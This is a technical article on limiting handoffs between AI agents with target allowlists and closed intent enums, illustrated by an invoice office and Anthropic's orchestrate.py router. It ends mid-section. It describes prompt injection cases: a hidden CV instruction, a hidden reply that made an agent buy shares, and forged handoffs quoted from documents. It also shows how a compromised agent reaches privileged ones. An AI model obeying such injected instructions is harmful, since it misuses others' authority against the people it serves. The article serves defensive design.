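# Target Allowlists and Closed Intent Enums in Multi-Agent AI Systems

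## What are target allowlists and closed intent enums for?

Target allowlists and closed intent enums restrict the messages that AI agents send one another. A target allowlist is the list of agents to which an agent may send messages, and the system refuses messages to any other target. A closed intent enum is a fixed set of named requests, such as "match this invoice", and agents can send only those requests. (An enum, short for enumeration, is a data type whose possible values are listed in advance.) Developers use the two together to limit what an attacker can do after gaining control of one agent. That agent can still send messages, but only a few kinds and only to a few recipients.

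### Agents, handoffs and an invoice office

An agent here is a language model that can act, either by using tools (programs that search a database or send an email, for example) or by passing work to other agents. In *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*, Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain that a language model can write a plan for a trip, whereas an agent can buy the tickets and book the hotel. They add that developers increasingly build each agent for one narrow domain, so a whole job needs several of them.

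A handoff is a message by which one agent passes a task, or control of a conversation, to another. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a documentation page for its agent-building toolkit, describes a customer support application with separate agents for order status, refunds and common questions. Docker's *Handoff Tool* distinguishes transferring a conversation, after which the receiving agent deals directly with the user, from delegating a sub-task and collecting the result. Delegation usually requires a coordinator, an agent that divides a job and gives the parts to others. In the manager-style workflow in OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, the coordinator calls specialists as helpers and stays responsible for the final answer. Slides hosted by NIST, the US standards institute, show the same arrangement.

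A router can also sit between sender and target. It is ordinary program code, outside any model, that checks a handoff and delivers or refuses it. Docker's documentation uses "router" differently, for an agent that classifies users' requests. That agent is itself a language model, so an attacker can manipulate it like any other.

An invoice office might run on six agents. The reader, the only agent that opens material from outside the company, extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank details from incoming emails and attachments and passes them to the coordinator. The ledger checker compares invoices with the company's accounts. The supplier records agent looks up what the company has on file about a supplier and can propose changes to it. The payments agent, the only one that can move money, queues payments for the bank. The mail agent sends the supplier a remittance advice,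 the note that announces a payment.

### How a document can take over an agent

The reader's job exposes it to prompt injection, which is text in a document, message or web page that a model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter whose system tells a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model complies. The candidate had no access to the system and only had to write something that it would later process.

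Older software had a similar weakness, which engineers have largely fixed. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something else, such as a name, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in advance what is command and what is data, so that the database cannot run the data. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, which includes both the developer's instruction and the stranger's CV. Training a model to favour instructions over data makes injection harder, as does marking the untrusted passages, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever stop it completely. He is even more wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an attack. He advises putting more of the effort into deterministic safeguards,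 meaning code outside the model that limits what the system can do even after an injection has worked.

This gets a lot of attention, but it is less clear how often it happens in practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first on the risk list of OWASP, a non-profit security foundation, for the third year running, although relatively few incidents have been recorded. The ranking therefore reflects practitioners' concern rather than counted losses. OWASP's separate list for agents (2025) includes identity and privilege abuse and insecure communication between agents, citing spoofed messages that misdirected whole clusters of agents.

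An agent is compromised when an attacker controls some or all of its outputs. Anyone who can email the invoice office can try to compromise the agent that reads its email.

### The confused deputy

A compromised reader agent cannot pay anyone because it has no access to the bank, but it can send a message to an agent that does have access. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy, in which a weak component gets a stronger one to misuse its legitimate authority.

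The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to any file there. The billing records were in the same directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing information.

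No check had malfunctioned. The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who started it and its own licence to write in the directory, and it could not specify which one it was using for each file. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds each inadequate. Checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files in the directory unprotected, and banning writes to the whole directory would block people who had good reason to write there. Such rules accumulated until the conditions for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

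His own remedy was the capability, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined as an unforgeable ticket proving its holder's right to a particular object. Under that scheme, a customer supplies a ticket for the output file instead of a name, so a customer with no ticket for the billing file cannot designate it as the output file.

In the invoice office, the payments agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It is authorized to queue payments, and if it acts on any message it receives, the reader agent can in effect queue them too. The payments agent is also harder to fix than the compiler. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because engineers can correct a compiler that mixes up its authorities, but they have no equivalent correction for a model that mixes up instructions and data.

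Researchers have already found this pattern among agents. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) recounts a finding by the security company AppOmni about Now Assist, a product of the business software firm ServiceNow. Agents with few privileges could exploit the product's agent-discovery feature to enlist agents with more privileges and extract data through them. Kolhe also describes a demonstration by the research group Unit 42 in which a financial assistant asked a malicious research assistant for market news. The reply contained a hidden instruction along with the news, and the financial assistant bought ten shares while the user saw only the summary. Kolhe builds security products for agents at the identity company Okta, so he benefits if the problem looks large, and neither case is a recorded theft. Both cases still show that a weak agent needs no privileges of its own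 if it can communicate with a stronger one.

### Least privilege and refusal by default

Target allowlists and closed intent enums apply principles much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms in a 1975 paper, and Levchenko's lecture *Principles* (2017) reprints them. Under one of these, least privilege, every program and user works with only the privileges the job requires. This mainly limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also helps anyone investigating the misuse of a privilege, because fewer programs could have been responsible.

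Refusal by default, which the paper calls "fail-safe defaults", means that a system starts from no access and lists the conditions under which it grants some. The argument for it is that mistakes are easier to notice. If an administrator forgets an entry on a list of permissions, a legitimate request fails, somebody complains, and the administrator adds the entry. If the forgotten entry belonged on a list of prohibitions, access stays open and ordinary work continues, so the mistake may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. A designer who tried to list everything the reader must *not* send would run this risk, and also couldn't list every way to phrase a prohibited request in natural language.

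### The two restrictions

A handoff has up to three parts that matter here: its target; its intent, which is the kind of request it makes; and its payload, the data it carries besides. The target allowlist governs the target and the closed intent enum governs the intent. For the invoice office, a designer who follows least privilege might arrive at these permissions:

| Sender | Target | Permitted intents |
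|---|---|---|
| Reader | Coordinator | `invoice_received` |
| Coordinator | Ledger checker | `check_balance`, `match_invoice` |
| Coordinator | Supplier records | `read_record`, `propose_change` |
| Coordinator | Payments | `queue_payment` |
| Payments | Mail | `send_remittance_advice` |

That makes five pairs of sender and target, and seven permitted combinations of sender, target and intent. Six agents could form thirty such pairs, so the router refuses twenty-five of them outright. The results that the ledger checker and supplier records return to the coordinator do not appear in the table, because they answer a handoff and are not handoffs themselves. (Unit 42's hidden instruction travelled in just such an answer.)

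The table is a per-source list, meaning that each sender has its own targets. A global list, with one set of targets for all senders, would have to include payments because the coordinator needs it, so the reader could send to payments too. Common toolkits support per-source lists. In OpenAI's toolkit, each agent has its own list of handoff targets. In Microsoft's (2026), the developer declares one-way links between agents, and an agent can hand off only to those its own links point to.

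Closed intents are less standard. A handoff in OpenAI's toolkit carries the entire previous conversation unless the developer filters it, and a typed input is optional. The documentation's example of a typed input is a "reason" for escalating a case, which the model fills with free text. A compromised agent could write anything in that field, whereas a closed enum would limit it to a fixed list of values.

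David C passes on a stricter rule, suggested in an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own. This is attractively simple, and it is a good reason to keep the reader away from payments. Applied literally, though, it would also cut the coordinator off from payments, because the coordinator works indirectly with the same supplier's data. The office could then not pay an emailed invoice without a person stepping in. The two restrictions are less strict. They let the supplier's data travel towards payments, but only by a fixed route and under fixed names.

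Allowlists and enums would not have saved Tymshare's billing file either. The customer was allowed to run the compiler, and requesting debugging output was ordinary. The damage came from the file name, which is payload in the terms used here. Hardy leaves it as an exercise for his readers to show that access lists do not solve the problem. Stopping that customer would have required resource authorization, which checks at the moment of action whether a specific action on a specific resource is permitted. Allowlists and enums reduce how many deputies a compromised agent can approach and how many kinds of request it can make, but they do not make any deputy harder to confuse.

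Fixed sets of message types date from at least the early 1990s, when KQML, a language for communication between software agents, labelled each message with a type such as "tell" or "ask". The standards body FIPA later defined a library of "communicative acts" that included "inform" and "request". Both were meant to let programs by different makers understand one another. A sender could use a FIPA "request" to ask for any action the receiver could perform, so the label did little to limit the sender, whereas `match_invoice` names one job.

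### Why tool permissions and prompts are not enough

Most systems already limit which tools each agent can use, but this covers only half the problem. Tool permissions control only what an agent can do itself. The reader's permissions rightly exclude the bank, but they don't limit what the reader can get the payments agent to do. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, therefore treat the boundary between agents and tools separately from the boundary between agents. They argue that when a message crosses between agents, it should remain "a bounded contribution" and not become a control signal for the others. This distinction is easy to lose in code because toolkits often present handoffs to the model as ordinary tools. In OpenAI's toolkit, for example, a handoff to a refund agent appears as a tool called `transfer_to_refund_agent`.

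The other shortcut, writing a rule such as "never send anything to payments" into the prompt, is a weak barrier against an attacker because the model receives the rule as text alongside the malicious email and may follow either. Prompts are still useful for describing handoffs, which OpenAI recommends so that models use them properly. Microsoft places the restriction "at the workflow level rather than in prompts" for its handoffs, and Jing and colleagues find the same preference for structural enforcement across recent research on agent safety. A router that compares a target with a list doesn't interpret the email, so text in the email can't change which targets the router allows.

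## How is a handoff checked before it is delivered?

Anthropic has published a short example of a router that checks where a handoff is going but barely limits the requests it can carry.

The program belongs to a set of finance templates that Anthropic released in May 2026. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* announces ten of them, for jobs such as screening customer files and closing the books at month-end. Some of these agents depend on one another. For example, the general ledger reconciler checks a firm's main accounts against its more detailed records and can hand any discrepancies it finds to the month-end closer. The Python script `orchestrate.py` carries these handoffs. Anthropic presents it as a "reference event loop", meaning sample code for firms to adapt.

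The account below relies on third-party descriptions, so the official file may differ in places. A Thai-language guide, also titled *orchestrate.py*, reprints much of the code. Two chapters of a commentary on the repository, *Architecture* and *Design Patterns & Notable Decisions*, explain how the script fits in with the rest of the repository.

### From one agent's text to another agent's input

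Whoever runs the script gives it the identifier of one session, which is a running conversation with one agent. They also supply a table that matches agents' names to the identifiers under which the firm has deployed them. The script then reads the session's output as it arrives, ignores everything except message text, and searches each piece of text for a handoff. A handoff here is a passage in the agent's ordinary message, written in JSON, a notation that puts named values between braces. The Thai guide gives this example:

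```
{"type":"handoff_request","target_agent":"earnings-reviewer","payload":{"event":"Analyze Q4 earnings"}}
```

When the script finds such a passage, it parses the text into data that a program can inspect. It then compares the target with `ALLOWED_TARGETS`, a list written into the code. If the target is not on the list, the script drops the handoff and continues reading. The guide prints nine names, whereas *Design Patterns & Notable Decisions* counts ten. The printed list omits the template that prepares meetings, and it is unclear whether Anthropic left it out on purpose.

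The payload must match a schema, a formal description of the fields it may contain and what each may hold. The `event` field is required and can hold any text of up to 2,000 characters. The optional `context_ref` field refers to a document and can hold up to 256 characters from a restricted set. Any other field makes the payload invalid.

After a handoff passes, the script looks up the target's address in the operator's table and drops the handoff if it finds no entry. The table therefore also works as another allowlist. In the guide's example it contains only the earnings reviewer, so that copy of the script can't reach any other agent, even if `ALLOWED_TARGETS` permits it. Each copy listens to a single session, so a firm could get per-source lists by running one copy for each source agent, each with its own table, even though the code contains only a global list.

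The script delivers the handoff through a call that "steers" the target agent by giving it the `event` text as input. It has just checked `context_ref` but does not pass it on. A firm's own scheduling software starts ordinary jobs with the same kind of call. *Architecture* gives the example of a written instruction to reconcile the ledger for a particular trading date. The receiving agent thus gets up to 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words, written by another agent in the same form as an order from the firm, and the printed call includes nothing to distinguish the two.

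So the script checks the target against an allowlist but doesn't restrict the intent. Despite its name, the `event` field accepts any sentence, not just a label like `invoice_received`, and another of the guide's examples is a polite request to analyze an earnings report. In the invoice office, a global allowlist has to include the payments agent, so a compromised reader could use this script to send that agent 300 words of the attacker's instructions.

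Anthropic's repository for legal work contains a script of the same name. The contributor guide, *CLAUDE.md*, lists it among the repository's programs, and *claude-for-legal* describes it, again, as a reference event loop that routes handoff requests. Neither specifies which requests the script accepts, so it is unclear whether the legal version has a closed intent enum. Other projects do have such lists. *Task Types Reference*, the documentation of a small open-source project, names 27 permitted task types, including `doc-sync` and `security-audit`, and marks two, `build-refactor` and `agent-deploy`, as needing approval.

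### A search pattern that stops at the wrong brace

The Thai guide prints the pattern with which the script finds handoffs:

```
\{"type":\s*"handoff_request".*?\}
```

It matches an opening brace, the label that marks a handoff, and everything after that up to the first closing brace. But a handoff with a payload has two closing braces, one for the payload and one for the handoff as a whole. Tracing the pattern by hand over the guide's example (this report's own check, which none of the descriptions contains) gives the following capture:

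```
{"type":"handoff_request","target_agent":"earnings-reviewer","payload":{"event":"Analyze Q4 earnings"}
```

A JSON parser rejects the guide's example as incomplete because the last brace is missing. According to the guide, the script silently skips anything it cannot parse, so the example would never arrive.

The same thing happens to every legitimate handoff. The schema requires the payload to be a JSON object, which ends in a closing brace, and the pattern requires the label to come before it. A handoff with no payload would get through the search but then fail the schema, which requires an `event`. The guide's example of a handoff spread over several lines fails earlier, because the pattern does not allow the line break between the opening brace and the label.

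The official script may work correctly. The guide and *Architecture* both place the pattern on lines 40 to 42 of the file, but the guide shows only one line, which may be a shortened version of the original. Adding a second closing brace to the end of the pattern would be enough to capture the example. A more reliable fix would be to locate the opening brace and use a JSON parser to find the end of the object, since a parser tracks nesting and ignores braces inside quoted text.

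The printed loop has two more weaknesses. It searches each piece of text separately, so it would miss a handoff that the platform split across two pieces. It also takes only the first match in each piece, so if an agent quoted a handoff from a document and then made a genuine one, the script would process only the quotation. This second weakness helps an attacker, while most of the others only stop legitimate work.

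### Forged handoffs, tool calls and typed events

Anthropic's developers warn about the quotation problem in a comment at the top of the script, which *Design Patterns & Notable Decisions* reproduces. They note that the text the script searches comes from an agent working downstream of untrusted documents. An attacker could put a passage in the form of a handoff into a document, and if the agent repeated it, the script would treat it as the agent's own request.

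This is easier for the attacker than ordinary prompt injection because the model only has to quote the text, not obey it. Quoting is a normal part of summarizing a document or reporting something odd in it. An agent trying to warn about a suspicious passage could deliver the forged handoff by reproducing the passage word for word. The templates make this harder by restricting what agents that read outside documents may return. The developers also cite the target list and the payload schema as mitigations. These limit where a forged handoff can go and how long it can be, but neither can be used to distinguish it from a real one.

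For production use, the developers recommend a dedicated tool call or a typed event that "the model cannot produce by quoting document text". A tool call goes in a part of the model's output reserved for requests to programs, and the platform passes that part on separately from the message. A router that reads only tool calls never searches the message, so it doesn't act on a handoff quoted there. An injection can still cause the agent to make a harmful tool call itself, so the lists of allowed targets and intents are still needed.

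A typed event is a message between programs with a label for its kind, such as "text" or "handoff". A tool call can reach the router as a typed event. Ordinary code can also create one without calling the model, for instance when the reconciler's report file appears in the expected folder. An attacker who controls the model's words cannot directly produce an event that ordinary code creates, but such events suit only handoffs that always follow the same step.

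Anthropic's developers may have had little choice but to use text. *Design Patterns & Notable Decisions* explains that Managed Agents, the Anthropic service that runs these agents, had no built-in handoff at the time. The service has since gained something close to one, a multi-agent feature whose public beta *Claude Managed Agents* dates to 6 May 2026. Hightower (2026), in *Claude Managed Agents X*, describes a coordinator that delegates to a preset roster of agents, exactly one level deep. Such a roster amounts to a target allowlist for one sender, but it probably does not replace the script. The month-end closer has its own workers, so putting it on the reconciler's roster would create a second level of delegation. The repository's tests also forbid this, on the grounds that deeper hierarchies become too hard to audit.

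Other toolkits already have typed handoffs, often for reasons unrelated to attackers. AWS calls a handoff "a data contract before it is a workflow step" and warns that without a contract, the receiving agent either asks for more information or guesses. PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agents, checks each payload against a declared structure and immediately raises an error if it doesn't fit, which is easier to debug than a silent skip.

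A typed handoff can still carry almost any content. In PraisonAI's example, a researcher agent passes a writer agent a free-text summary, a list of citations and a confidence score. Anthropic's developer documentation includes an example tool that an agent uses to report its findings. The tool restricts severity to four values but leaves the summary, claims and evidence open. A program can process such a report reliably, but an attacker who controls the reporting agent can still write anything in the open fields.

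The checking code needs protection as well. AgentTeamsModule's *handoff_payloads* describes a validator designed to guard against six weaknesses. The first is a schema so permissive that passing it means little, and the 2,000-character `event` field is nearly that permissive. The second is a system that warns about violations but always delivers the handoff anyway. A schema can also contain text that injects instructions into a model, or take so long to evaluate that it stalls the system. The last two are references that lead to the wrong schema file and schema versions that differ between sender and receiver. The module treats a handoff as typed only if both steps declare a schema. This makes gradual adoption easier but conflicts with refusal by default, because a handoff goes unchecked when a developer forgets the declaration.

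### Checking sender, target, intent and arguments together

A router for the invoice office could restrict what `orchestrate.py` leaves open. In the pseudocode below, each rule covers one permitted combination of sender, target and intent. The rule also specifies the arguments (the named values in the payload) and the wording of the instruction the receiving agent sees.

```
RULES
  coordinator -> ledger_checker : match_invoice
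      arguments:  invoice_id = "INV-" followed by six digits
                  amount     = a positive number
      template:   "Compare invoice {invoice_id}, for {amount}, with the ledger."
```

  coordinator -> payments : queue_payment
      arguments:  invoice_id = "INV-" followed by six digits
      template:   "Queue the payment recorded for invoice {invoice_id}."

  (one rule for each of the other five combinations)

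WHEN a handoff arrives from a session
  sender = the agent that the system started in that session
  rule   = the rule for (sender, handoff.target, handoff.intent)
  if there is no such rule:                     refuse and log
  if the arguments do not fit the rule exactly: refuse and log
  instruction = the rule's template, filled in with the arguments
  deliver the instruction to handoff.target, and log
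```

The router has to look up sender, target and intent as one combination. If it checked each against a separate list, a `queue_payment` handoff from the reader to payments would pass, because the reader is a legitimate sender, payments is a legitimate target, and `queue_payment` is a legitimate intent. The office's table contains three senders, five targets and seven intents. It permits only seven combinations, but separate lists would accept 91, even excluding handoffs from an agent to itself.

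The same rule covers arguments because each intent needs different ones. `match_invoice` includes an amount because the ledger checker has to compare the emailed figure with the accounts. Leaving an argument out is usually a stronger restriction than validating it. For example, `queue_payment` has no amount field, so the payments agent must take the amount from the company's own records, and a compromised coordinator has nowhere to enter a larger one.

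In Anthropic's script, the sending agent writes the receiving agent's instructions, whereas with the template a developer writes them in advance and the sending agent supplies only an invoice number or an amount. The template resembles a parameterised query, except that the receiving model, unlike a database, could still obey an instruction hidden in an inserted value. It therefore helps only as long as the values are too restricted to contain an instruction. A six-digit number is restricted enough, but a 500-character "reason" field would bring back much of the problem.

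The router can confirm that `INV-004211` has the form of an invoice number and that the coordinator may ask for its payment, but not that the company owes the money. The program that queues payments has to perform resource authorization when it acts, checking that the invoice exists, has the necessary approval and is still unpaid.

### Why the sender's identity must come from the session

A per-source list is useful only if the router can identify the sender of each handoff. A `sender` field in the handoff is not enough, because the agent that writes the handoff would also write the field. A compromised reader could name the coordinator as sender and receive the coordinator's permissions. Any agent could use any other agent's permissions this way, so the per-source list would be no stricter than a global one.

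The router should instead identify the sender from a session record that the agent cannot write. When the system starts an agent, it opens a session and can record which agent runs in it. Any handoff that arrives through that session comes from that agent, even if the message names a different one. One agent may have many sessions (the earnings reviewer can run a separate one for each company it covers), so the record has to map each session to its agent.

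The function that checks handoffs in Anthropic's script receives only the text, so it applies the same nine target names whichever agent wrote the handoff. A small change would let it check targets by source agent. The operator already names the session that the script reads and could supply the source agent's name as well. The function could then look up the targets permitted for that name.

The router can also use sessions to identify which job an agent is working on. If the office opens a new coordinator session for every invoice, the router can record the invoice number at the start and reject a request to pay any other invoice. An attacker who compromised the coordinator through one email could not then use that session to trigger payments on the day's other invoices.

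This works only while agents can't use one another's sessions. If the reader got the access key to the coordinator's session, the router would mistake the reader for the coordinator. A session also identifies only the agent that sent a handoff, not whoever influenced that agent. When the reader gives the coordinator a false amount and the coordinator passes it on, the router correctly records the coordinator as the sender. This is the confused deputy problem again, and authentication between the two agents doesn't prevent it.

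### Why the check must sit outside the model

A language model that replaced the router might catch suspicious requests that fit every rule, but it would be as vulnerable to prompt injection as the sender. Code that looks up three names in a table always returns the same result for the same names.

In the finance templates, the agents that read outside documents are supposed to return data in a fixed format. According to *Design Patterns & Notable Decisions*, Anthropic's platform does not enforce that format. The deployment script removes the format description before it creates the agent, and a separate program, `validate.py`, has to check the results while the system runs. If a firm deploys the agents without running `validate.py`, the format is not enforced.

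The router must also be the only way to deliver a handoff. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object. In Anthropic's design, any program with the right key can deliver a handoff by calling the platform. One worker in the model-building template can run shell commands inside a sandbox, an isolated environment. If that sandbox contained the key and allowed connections to the platform, a compromised worker could bypass the router and instruct other agents directly. Nothing suggests that the templates are set up this way, but a firm adapting them has to make sure its own version isn't. The key should be available to the router and not to any agent.

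### What constrained decoding adds

The checks so far inspect a handoff after the model has written it. Constrained decoding acts earlier, by letting the model write only text that fits a schema. Model providers offer features for this. Anthropic's developer documentation, for example, lists structured outputs and strict tool use.

For each token that it writes, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model picks one. Under constrained decoding, that software first works out which tokens could still lead to a valid result. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one. If *A* is the set of tokens still allowed and *p*(*t*) is the model's original probability for token *t*, the new probability is

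*p′*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ<sub>*u* ∈ *A*</sub> *p*(*u*) for any *t* in *A*, and 0 for any other token.

Suppose the coordinator is writing a handoff to the supplier records agent, whose permitted intents are `read_record` and `propose_change`, and, for simplicity, that each intent is a single token. An injected instruction has led the model to give 90% probability to `delete_record`, 8% to `propose_change` and 2% to `read_record`. The software removes `delete_record`, so the model cannot write it, however much the injected instruction raises its probability. The software then divides the other two probabilities by their total, 0.10, which gives 80% for `propose_change` and 20% for `read_record`.

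This gives the output the right fields with the right names and matching braces, and the router no longer has to handle near misses such as `matchInvoice` for `match_invoice`. A developer can also give each agent a schema that contains only that agent's targets and intents, so a per-source list applies while the model is still writing. Generation can still stop early, for example at a length limit, and leave an incomplete handoff.

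Constrained decoding also loses some of the evidence that refusals provide, unless the enum includes a value for "none of these". In the example, a router would have refused `delete_record` and logged the attempt, which might have alerted somebody to the injection. Constrained decoding turned the attempt into a well-formed request to change or read a record, so nothing unusual appears in the log. The same substitution can happen to legitimate requests, because a model that needs something outside the enum still has to choose one of the listed names.

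The router is still necessary because constrained decoding protects only calls for which a developer has enabled it with the correct schema. It does not cover handoffs from other sources, such as an older agent that still writes them as text. Implementations may also support only part of the schema language and leave some checks, such as length limits, to later code. A schema describes the form of a message, so it cannot establish which session the message came from or whether the invoice it names belongs to the current job. If the router repeats the schema check when a handoff arrives, it can refuse an unauthorized handoff that a mistake in the model's configuration allowed.

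## How far does a target allowlist limit a compromised agent?

A router that refuses unlisted targets controls where an agent can send a handoff, but the receiving agent may then send handoffs of its own, which can also pass the router's check. A compromised reader in the invoice office can therefore influence the payments agent without contacting it directly, if the coordinator passes the manipulation on. The protection depends on which routes the lists leave open between agents, as well as on how short each list is.

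### Counting the agents within reach

These routes are easier to see in a diagram that shows each agent as a point and each permitted handoff as an arrow from sender to target. An agent's reachable set is every agent it can influence, directly or through others. It includes the agent's direct targets, the targets of those agents, and so on until no new agents turn up.

Without an allowlist, each of *n* agents can address all the others, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) arrows. The office's six agents have 30, and the reader agent can reach the other five directly.

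A global allowlist doesn't limit which other agents the reader can target. Each of them is the target of some legitimate handoff, so the strictest global list that still lets the office work omits only the reader. That list blocks handoffs from the other five agents to the reader, but the reader can still send handoffs to all five, and it is the agent that strangers can write to.

The per-source list permits five handoffs, and only one of them starts at the reader. But the reader can still reach every other agent. It can reach the coordinator in one handoff; the ledger checker, supplier records and payments in two; and mail in three.

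| Permitted handoffs | Arrows | Agents the reader reaches directly | Agents in its reachable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Global list without the reader | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Per-source list | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Per-source list without coordinator → payments | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| The same four, plus ledger checker → mail | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Deleting the arrow from the coordinator to payments shrinks the reachable set to three agents. Mail drops out along with payments, because only the payments agent could send to it. Suppose somebody then lets the ledger checker send handoffs to mail, so that it can ask suppliers about mismatched invoices. This puts mail back within the reader's reach, and the mail agent can send information out of the company. A reviewer who looks only at the new arrow could easily miss this, because the ledger checker can't move money. It is therefore better to recompute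 the reachable sets after every change, which a program can do instantly for six agents.

If the arrow to payments were left out permanently, a person would have to queue every payment. To pay emailed invoices automatically, an office needs some route from the reader to the payments agent. A target allowlist can only reduce the number of routes to one, from the 65 that visit no agent twice when there is no list.

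The list does more to contain the other agents. The payments agent can reach only mail, and the ledger checker, supplier records and mail can't send handoffs to anyone. The six reachable sets add up to 10 pairs of agents, compared with 30 without a list. The total of 10 is a bit too favorable because it ignores the answers that the ledger checker and supplier records return to the coordinator. An attacker who planted text in a supplier's stored record could use such an answer to manipulate the coordinator. Counting the two answers as arrows raises the total to 18.

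Handoffs back to an earlier agent have the same effect. Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) describes a shop with four agents, for triage, orders, returns and suspected fraud. The developer permits seven of the twelve possible handoffs. Orders and returns can pass a customer to each other or back to triage, which saves a turn and keeps the context, and returns can escalate a case to fraud. As a result, triage, orders and returns can each reach all three other agents, directly or through other agents. The allowlist contains an attacker who compromises the fraud agent, which has no outgoing handoffs, but does little to contain one who starts at any other agent.

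### How likely a manipulation is to get through

An agent in the reachable set is not necessarily compromised. Every agent along the route has to fall for the manipulation, and all but the last have to pass it on. Suppose that each handoff carries the manipulation into the next agent with probability at most *q*, independently of the others. The probability that it gets through *d* handoffs in a row is then at most

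*q*<sup>*d*</sup>.

In the office, *d* is 1 for the coordinator, 2 for payments and 3 for mail. If *q* is 50%, a compromised reader manipulates the payments agent at most 25% of the time, compared with 50% if it could send to payments directly. At a *q* of 10%, the list reduces the risk from 10% to 1%, but at 90% only from 90% to 81%. Extra handoffs therefore reduce the risk by the largest proportion when the agents are already hard to manipulate, and they are a poor substitute for making agents hard to manipulate. The value of *q* has to be measured in experiments.

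The formula covers one attempt along one route. An attacker can usually send more than one email, and a 1% chance of success per email becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over a hundred emails if the attempts are independent. If several routes lead to the same agent, the bound is the sum over all the routes.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the handoffs are independent. If the coordinator and the payments agent run on the same model, a text that fools one is more likely to fool the other. In an extreme case, half of all malicious texts fool the model every time and the other half never do. Each handoff then has a 50% chance of passing the manipulation on, and the formula gives 12.5% for mail. The actual figure is 50%, because any text that gets past the coordinator also gets past every other agent.

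The same thing happens in milder form whenever some texts are more persuasive than others. Let *Q* be the chance that a given text gets through one handoff, and let *q* be the average of *Q* over all the texts an attacker might send. The chance of getting through *d* handoffs is the average of *Q*<sup>*d*</sup>, which is at least *q*<sup>*d*</sup> and can be as high as *q*. Without independence, the only safe upper bound is *q*, because the extra handoffs may add no protection.

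Shared models are common. According to *Design Patterns & Notable Decisions*, each of Anthropic's finance templates specifies the same version of Claude for all its agents and leaves it to the firm to choose different ones. Using different models should make the handoffs more independent, though probably not fully, since models from different companies may share weaknesses. A manipulation may also lose force when an agent summarizes it or reduces it to a few fixed fields, which would make later handoffs harder to get through than the first.

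That effect disappears if the system gives every agent the original text. According to Microsoft's *Design agent handoff message schemas*, a training unit for its agent framework, all agents in a workflow receive the full conversation after every turn, even when the developer declares which handoffs are allowed. The declared routes determine only which agent takes over next.

With such sharing, the invoice office's payments agent would receive, word for word, whatever the reader had copied from the email as soon as it took over. The coordinator could pass along the malicious text without being fooled, simply by handing over an invoice for payment as it does every day. A route with two handoffs would then contain only one real barrier, and the bound would be *q* instead of *q*<sup>2</sup>.

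OpenAI's toolkit also passes on the earlier conversation unless a developer filters it. OpenAI supplies ready-made filters, including one that removes all tool calls from the history, but removing only the tool calls leaves the agents' messages in place, including any malicious text they quote. The router from the previous section avoids this problem by delivering only a fixed sentence containing an invoice number. Without a similar restriction on what gets passed on, the distance between two agents in the allowlist gives little protection.

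### One level of delegation

Anthropic's finance templates also limit how long a route can be. In each template, a main agent delegates to workers, and the repository's tests report an error if a worker has agents of its own. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the platform also enforces this rule by rejecting a request to create an agent if it lists another agent that can itself delegate.

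*Design Patterns & Notable Decisions* justifies the one-level rule by arguing that it makes auditing easier and that each extra handoff gives an attacker another chance to reach a worker that can write files. The second argument is only partly convincing, because flattening a system doesn't remove any agents and may bring the dangerous ones closer. Under the rule, the office's coordinator would have the other five agents as its workers. The payments agent could no longer send handoffs to mail, so the coordinator would have to. Mail would then be two steps from the reader instead of three.

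A better argument for the rule is that a compromised worker can't send handoffs. It can only return an answer to the main agent, so every route from one worker to another passes through the main agent, and the designer can concentrate the checks there.

In the ledger reconciler, for example, the reader handles outside documents but can only read and search files, and its answer must fit a schema. A critic agent checks the claimed discrepancies against trusted sources before they go to the resolver, the only worker that can write files.

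An injection written in English can survive the schema, although *Design Patterns & Notable Decisions* argues that it cannot. The account field blocks it by forbidding spaces, but the field for references to evidence permits letters, digits, spaces and full stops, up to 256 characters per entry, which is ample for a short English sentence. The main agent therefore still has to resist some manipulation by itself, though much less than if it read the documents directly.

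The rule makes the system less flexible because a specialist that needs help has to return to the main agent and wait, which takes an extra turn. The main agent also gets permissions it would not otherwise need. In the original office, only the payments agent could ask for a remittance advice, but in the flattened one, a compromised coordinator could request one to notify a supplier of a payment the office never made.

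The limit also applies only within one session. The reconciler can't have the month-end closer as a worker, but it can hand the closer work through `orchestrate.py`, which delivers the handoff to a separate session. The closer then delegates to its own workers, one of which can write files. A manipulation that started with the reconciler's reader could therefore reach that worker in three steps, through the reconciler and the closer, even though each session obeys the one-level rule.

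### Keeping only the tools that both agents hold

PraisonAI takes another approach. In its toolkit, an agent that receives a handoff keeps only the tools that the sender also has, minus any that the developer has blocked by name:

tools during the handoff = (sender's tools ∩ receiver's tools) − blocked tools

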